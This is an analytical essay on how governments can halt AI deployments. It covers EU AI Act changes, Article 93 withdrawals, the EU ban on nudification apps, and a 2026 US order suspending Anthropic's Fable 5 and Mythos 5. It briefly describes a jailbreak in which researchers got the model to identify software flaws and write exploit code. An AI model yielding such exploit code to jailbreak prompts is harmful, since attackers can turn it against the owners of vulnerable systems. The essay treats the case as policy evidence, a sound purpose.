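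The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Article 60, which previously covered a list of sensitive uses, now also covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The extended rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

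The same amendment postponed the main duties for companies that sell high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. For at least sixteen months, the Act therefore sets more conditions for testing a recruitment system than for selling one, though other laws, such as those on data protection, still apply.

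### Withdrawing a model from the EU market

Article 93 lets the European Commission require developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to comply with their duties, reduce a serious risk that affects the whole EU, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In EU product law, withdrawal stops further supply, while recall means getting a product back from its users or disabling it. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026). A developer that ignores a request under Article 93 can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

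The burden of proof lies mostly with the Commission. Before it can require a developer to reduce a risk, for instance, it has to evaluate the model and find a serious and well-supported concern. It can obtain access to the model, so it depends less on the developer's word than the California officials did on Cruise's. It may first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This could settle a dispute quickly if the developer cooperates, but the Act sets no deadline for the dialogue, so a developer that wanted to keep selling could try to prolong it.

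After the outrage over Grok, the EU banned outright "nudification" apps, which make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent (Brussels Signal, *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules*, 2026). The ban also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It took effect on 2 December 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*), eleven months after people began using Grok to undress others in images.

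A company breaks the ban if it supplies a system intended to make such material. It also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes, and the company lacks reasonable safeguards both to prevent this and to correct reported misuse. Companies must now be willing to correct harm in order to sell the product. The European Union text suggests measuring safeguards against the state of the art, so a company whose system complies with requests that its competitors' systems refuse will struggle to claim it could have done no more.

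Eleven months is quick for legislation but far too slow for the people in the first pictures. The next case involving the same kind of harm should go faster, because an authority will no longer have to argue that the harm is serious enough to prohibit. When a new kind of harm appears, someone will have to make that argument again.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already forced a developer to withdraw a leading AI model within hours. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying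 Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury secretary.

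The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic answered that the flaws were minor and already known. It later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight completed it. This is good evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, although it comes from the company whose product was in dispute.

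The legal grounds were doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a set of countries that includes Russia and China, yet it applied to foreigners of every nationality.

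It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the claim that it does "a considerable stretch", because a user never receives the model's weights or code. The government's best reply is that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face. But he pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law clearly covered it.

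Users lost access to the models for more than two weeks. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). That seems exaggerated, since the models had been available for three days and Anthropic's older ones still worked. The order was meant to protect the public, but it also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating how dangerous the models were.

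On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers than before. The public therefore got a somewhat less useful model, protected against a technique that Anthropic says was never a serious threat.

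### Licensing without a statute

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI that expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that Commerce then imposed the "preclearance regime that order disclaimed". Other developers noticed, and on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. It waited to launch the model broadly until the administration cleared it to do so in July.

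Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, concludes that the government now decides which models companies may release, to whom and when, although Congress has passed no law giving it this power. Conner accepts that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but objects that companies will treat a request as an order once they have seen what happened to Anthropic. In October the government had still not published its "voluntary framework" for such releases. Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

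Under the present arrangement, a developer doesn't know what evidence would be enough, and outsiders can't tell whether the government asks the same of every developer. Licensing under a statute would at least make clear what a developer had to prove.

### Stopping first and arguing later

The cases differ greatly in speed, and the burden of proof explains only part of the difference.

| Case | Who had to prove what | Time from first evidence of trouble to the stop | In use during the dispute? |
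|---|---|---|---|
| Maize 1507 | The company, that the next step was safe enough | Not applicable | No |
| Makena | The company, that the benefit was real | About four years | Yes |
| Cruise | The state, that the cars were an unreasonable risk | 22 days | Not after the suspension |
| Nudification apps | Lawmakers, that the harm justified a ban | Eleven months | Yes, unless the company restricted them |
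| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody, in public | About a day | No |

Makena's manufacturer had to prove more than Cruise did, but its drug stayed in use far longer because the FDA, unlike California and the Commerce Department, had to resolve the dispute before it could act.

Stopping a product before an inquiry is finished makes sense if the product is likely enough to be dangerous. Suppose it does 10 units of good a day if it is safe and 40 units of net harm a day if it is dangerous, and let *p* be the probability that it is dangerous. Stopping it during the inquiry is better if 40*p* is greater than 10(1 − *p*), which is true when *p* is more than 20 per cent. A longer inquiry doesn't change this threshold, but it increases the loss from a wrong decision either way. The threshold is lower if the harm would be permanent, and higher if a sudden stop would itself injure people who depend on the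 product.

A hosted AI model is well suited to a temporary stop because its developer can bring it back unchanged. Fable 5 returned a day after the controls ended. The stronger objection to the June order is therefore that the government acted without a public standard, a time limit or a duty to explain itself, not that it acted before it had proof.

### Arbitrary use and capture

A government that can stop a deployment within a day can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc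 system", in which nobody can tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush an opponent. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other party's.

The order would have these faults even if it was fair to Anthropic, because nobody outside the government can check it. Conner wants Congress to permit temporary restrictions, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to override the restrictions. Anthropic proposes scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. If the company's tests were sound, the Amazon jailbreak would have scored low on the first measure. To dispute that score, the government would have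 had to give its reasons.

Letting companies write the scale is risky, however. Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and has offered staff and computing power to help the government test its models. Government testers need the help, but they may come to rely on the companies they are supposed to restrain. Koh and Sanguanmoo's quota has the same weakness if the regulator has no expertise of its own.

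Rasser supports creating an AI regulator, despite the objection that it would inevitably serve the industry or whoever held power. Without one, he argues, a private company's unchecked claim can decide the outcome, as it did with the June order. (Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, but it also develops its own models.) He proposes an agency created by statute, with its own resources, safeguards against capture and a range of remedies between doing nothing and a complete shutdown. The proposal is persuasive up to a point, since an agency with its own testers could have repeated Amazon's experiment over a weekend and asked for a better filter while the model stayed online. But a statute does not guarantee independence, and an agency whose budget depends on a hostile president or the industry it regulates could make the same mistakes.

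### Slow courts and downloaded copies

Courts are the usual protection against arbitrary orders, but none ruled on this one. Legion sued eleven days after the shutdown, the government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion then dropped its case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The legal question remains open, so the government could send the same kind of letter again. Anthropic did not join the suit and had good reasons not to antagonise the administration. Bove notes that it was preparing to sell shares to the public and relies heavily on federal contracts.

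Ordinary litigation is too slow to review an order that lasts eighteen days, while a full hearing before any action could take as long as the one for Makena. A law could avoid both problems by letting an agency suspend a model immediately but ending the suspension unless the agency justifies it to a judge within, say, two weeks. The developer would not have to sue, and the public would learn the agency's reasons.

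None of these powers extends to downloaded copies of a model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help with open weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Under Article 93, the Commission could order a developer to recall an open-weights model, but the developer could not fully comply. The nudification rules account for this limit by making the assessment of a company's corrective measures depend partly on how it released the system.

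American export rules may even encourage developers to publish their models' weights, which makes a deployment harder to correct. According to the Harvard Law Review, the rules exempt software that has already been widely distributed, so a developer that published its weights might escape an order like the one Anthropic received. Most companies would not give away a valuable model for that reason alone. But when a government suddenly shuts down hosted models, customers also have one more reason to prefer open weights.
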